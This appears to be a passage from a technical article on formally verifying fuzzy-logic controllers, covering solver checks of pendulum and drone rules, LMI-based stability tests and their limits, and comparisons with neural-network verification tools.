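For the pendulum, Arnett and colleagues used triangular sets and rewrote the controller as 36 polynomials, one for each cell between the peaks. As a test, they changed one rule so that it pushed a falling pendulum further over, and Z3 identified the faulty cell. A careful reader could probably have found the fault too, because the changed entry breaks the rule table's pattern. If the sets labelled "zero" peak at zero, a reader could also prove the property by checking the signs of 16 table entries for each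 direction, because the extreme torques lie at the corners of the cells.

The StarCraft results are better evidence that checking adds something. The trained tree played well, yet it broke three of the four limits. One limit said that an uninjured soldier who is not under attack should have a healing priority below 0.25. The checking program found a priority of 0.3 for a soldier in perfect health. This was the output of a single rule, so the designers changed its consequent from "low" to "very low". Being able to trace a violation to one rule and edit it is a real advantage of fuzzy systems. (All three authors work for Thales, which sells the software they used.)

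### The controller and the machine together

A controller can obey every limit on its actions and still let the machine fall over. To rule this out, engineers often model the machine itself as a TSK system, in which each rule gives a linear formula for how the state changes. If the controller is also a TSK system with the same antecedents, the state x, a list of readings such as angle and angular velocity, changes at the rate

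x′ = Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j G_ij x, where G_ij = A_i + B_i K_j

In rule i, the matrix A_i describes how the machine moves by itself, and B_i describes how it responds to the controls. K_j is the controller's formula in rule j.

The machine is stable if some quantity, like energy in a swinging pendulum with friction, is positive everywhere except at the target state and always falls. The usual candidate is V = xᵀPx, a sum of squares and products of the readings, with coefficients in a matrix P. V always falls if the following matrices are negative definite, which means that they give a negative number when multiplied by any non-zero x on both sides:

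G_iiᵀP + PG_ii for every rule i

(G_ij + G_ji)ᵀP + P(G_ij + G_ji) for every pair of different rules i and j

These conditions are called linear matrix inequalities because the unknown P appears only linearly. Standard optimisation software can search for a P that satisfies them all. For r rules there are r conditions of the first type and r(r − 1)/2 of the second. The total is r(r + 1)/2, which is 10 for four rules and 136 for 16. A policy trained separately usually has different antecedents from the model, so each pair of a model rule and a policy rule needs its own condition. With 16 model rules and 20 policy rules, there are 320 conditions.

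Rule explosion can occur in the model of the machine even if the policy has few rules. Gravity pulls on a pendulum in proportion to sin θ, which is not linear. For angles up to 60°, sin θ equals zθ for some z between 0.83 and 1, so two rules, one for each extreme value of z, can reproduce the pull exactly when blended with the right weights. Each additional nonlinear term can double the number of rules, so s terms need up to 2^s. Ten terms can require 1,024 rules and 524,800 conditions.

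The test can also fail on a stable machine. *On the Local Quadratic Stability of T-S Fuzzy Systems* (2023) attributes this mainly to the need for one P that works for every rule, and *Stabilization of Itô Stochastic T-S Models via Line Integral* (2020) also calls such a matrix hard to find. A related problem is that the conditions ignore where each rule applies. Suppose a machine with its controller has two readings, p and q, and follows one of two formulas:

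- Formula A: p′ = −0.1p + q and q′ = −10p − 0.1q
- Formula B: p′ = −0.1p + 10q and q′ = −p − 0.1q

If sharp rules apply A when p and q have the same sign and B when they have opposite signs, then p² + q² always falls and the machine is stable. Swapping the rules makes the state move about three times further from the target with each quarter turn. Passing the test would guarantee stability for both arrangements. Since the swapped one is unstable, no P can pass, and the test rejects the stable machine too.

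Newer tests reduce this problem. The 2023 study adds information about the membership functions near the target state, and *Harnessing Membership Function Dynamics for Stability Analysis of T-S Fuzzy Systems* (2024) replaces the usual V with a more flexible one.

For the pendulum, Arnett and colleagues instead chose a formula for V by hand and used Z3 to check whether V could ever rise. It could in 8 of the 36 cells, yet the pendulum settled in all their simulations, including 5,000 runs that started in those cells. In an earlier draft, they used a different V, which failed in only two cells.

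The choice of V can decide the result. An ordinary proportional-derivative controller that they built for comparison failed the test as well, but it is easy to prove stable. With the published constants, the pendulum's angle in radians follows

θ″ = −339θ − 22.8θ′ + 14.7 sin θ

and the quantity

V = ½θ′² + 169.5θ² − 14.7(1 − cos θ)

changes at the rate −22.8θ′², which is never positive. An inconclusive result may therefore mean only that nobody has found the right V yet.

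This kind of test shows that a machine settles at rest, but the main question for a walking robot is whether it can keep repeating a stride.

### How far neural-network verification reaches

Advocates of fuzzy systems often argue that solvers can check fuzzy rules but not large neural networks. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) describes a tree with 333 rules and 13 inputs that predicts how long an aircraft engine will last. The designers did not run a solver, but the paper argues that one could represent the tree exactly, and that this makes proofs about the tree possible, unlike proofs about an unconstrained network with a million parameters.

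In theory, fuzzy systems and neural networks differ less than this suggests. Many networks consist of linear pieces, like the one in front of the cart-pole rules, so a solver can represent them exactly too. Fuzzy systems with triangular sets consist of polynomial pieces, which are generally harder to check than linear ones. The main obstacle for both is the number of pieces.

Tools for verifying neural networks now attempt much larger problems than those in the published fuzzy proofs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a contest in which each program receives a network, a region of inputs and a claim about the outputs. The program must prove the claim or find a counterexample within a time limit. Programs earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

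The largest network in the contest has 138 million parameters and classifies images, but other problems are closer to control. One set is about whether a neural controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable, with a small network modelling the physics. Another concerns networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts, much as the engine tree does, and includes claims about which way the prediction should move. The tools can't necessarily solve every problem in the contest, and the questions about the image network cover only small changes to particular pictures, whereas the pendulum proof covered the controller's whole working range. Size also remains a problem for networks, since Kohler and colleagues found that checking times rose roughly exponentially with size even among small distilled ones.

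The winning program, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on each layer's outputs and, if the bounds are too loose, splits the problem into cases. This is a more sophisticated version of slicing the range of s in the cart-pole example.

One set of problems, directly relevant to readable copies of neural policies, compares a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images with a simpler model made of linear pieces. The task is to prove that the network's command stays within a fixed margin of the simpler model's throughout each region of inputs. To make this possible, a second network generates the images from four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading and two that represent changes in the surroundings. Unlike a fidelity percentage, such a proof would let an auditor apply findings about the copy to the original network, with a known margin of error, in every state the proof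 covers.

Researchers also check neural networks together with the machines they control. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to represent a barrier, a function that separates the states a machine can reach from the unsafe ones. A solver checks the barrier against a condition that is both necessary and sufficient, so it can refute a faulty barrier as well as confirm a valid one. A refuted barrier, like a failed V, doesn't show that the machine is unsafe.

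### A proof is not an explanation

Cook and colleagues proved that their fuzzy rules always turn a drone in the intended direction, yet drones collided twice in 8,252 simulated avoidance manoeuvres. In each case, two drones flying side by side turned away from each other, which took them out of view of each other's forward-facing sensors. With no memory of the danger, they turned back towards their destinations, and the cycle repeated until they were less than 60 m apart, the study's threshold for a collision. The proof was correct, but it covered only single decisions with the other drone in view.

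The question being checked can also be badly worded. Ernest and colleagues translated "very high" health as more than 0.75 and a "very low" priority as less than 0.25. A proof about those numbers supports the verbal claim only if people would choose the same thresholds. They also required that a tank never fire if the blast would hurt a friendly soldier. They adjusted the tree until it provably met this requirement, and the tank then held its fire while the enemy killed every soldier.

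Solvers find faults that people would almost certainly miss. While Cook and colleagues were developing the drones' decision logic, a checking program found that two drones approaching head-on could turn towards each other if their positions were offset by 0.000000000000005 degrees. The cause was a range of angles that left out one of its endpoints.

But a reader of the same system's rules might notice something that the proof did not address. One of the three rules says, in effect, "if the other drone is head-on, close and approaching fast, do not turn". Separate code handles encounters that are exactly head-on, but the rule still affects those that are nearly so. According to the published formula, the turn as a share of the maximum is

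(1 + q(1 − 4h))/2

Here h is the difference between the two drones' headings as a fraction of a full circle, up to 0.5 for head-on, and q rises from 0 towards 1 as the other drone comes closer, and rises further if it is approaching quickly. For a drone 18° from head-on and approaching at top speed, the turn weakens from 50 per cent of the maximum at 185 m to 23 per cent at 60 m. Cook and colleagues found that the turns were too weak, especially in head-on encounters, and multiplied them all by 1.58, but the turns still weaken as the danger grows.

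A reader suspicious of that rule could have the solver also check whether the turn ever weakens as an approaching drone gets closer. The formula shows that it does whenever the two headings differ by more than 90°.
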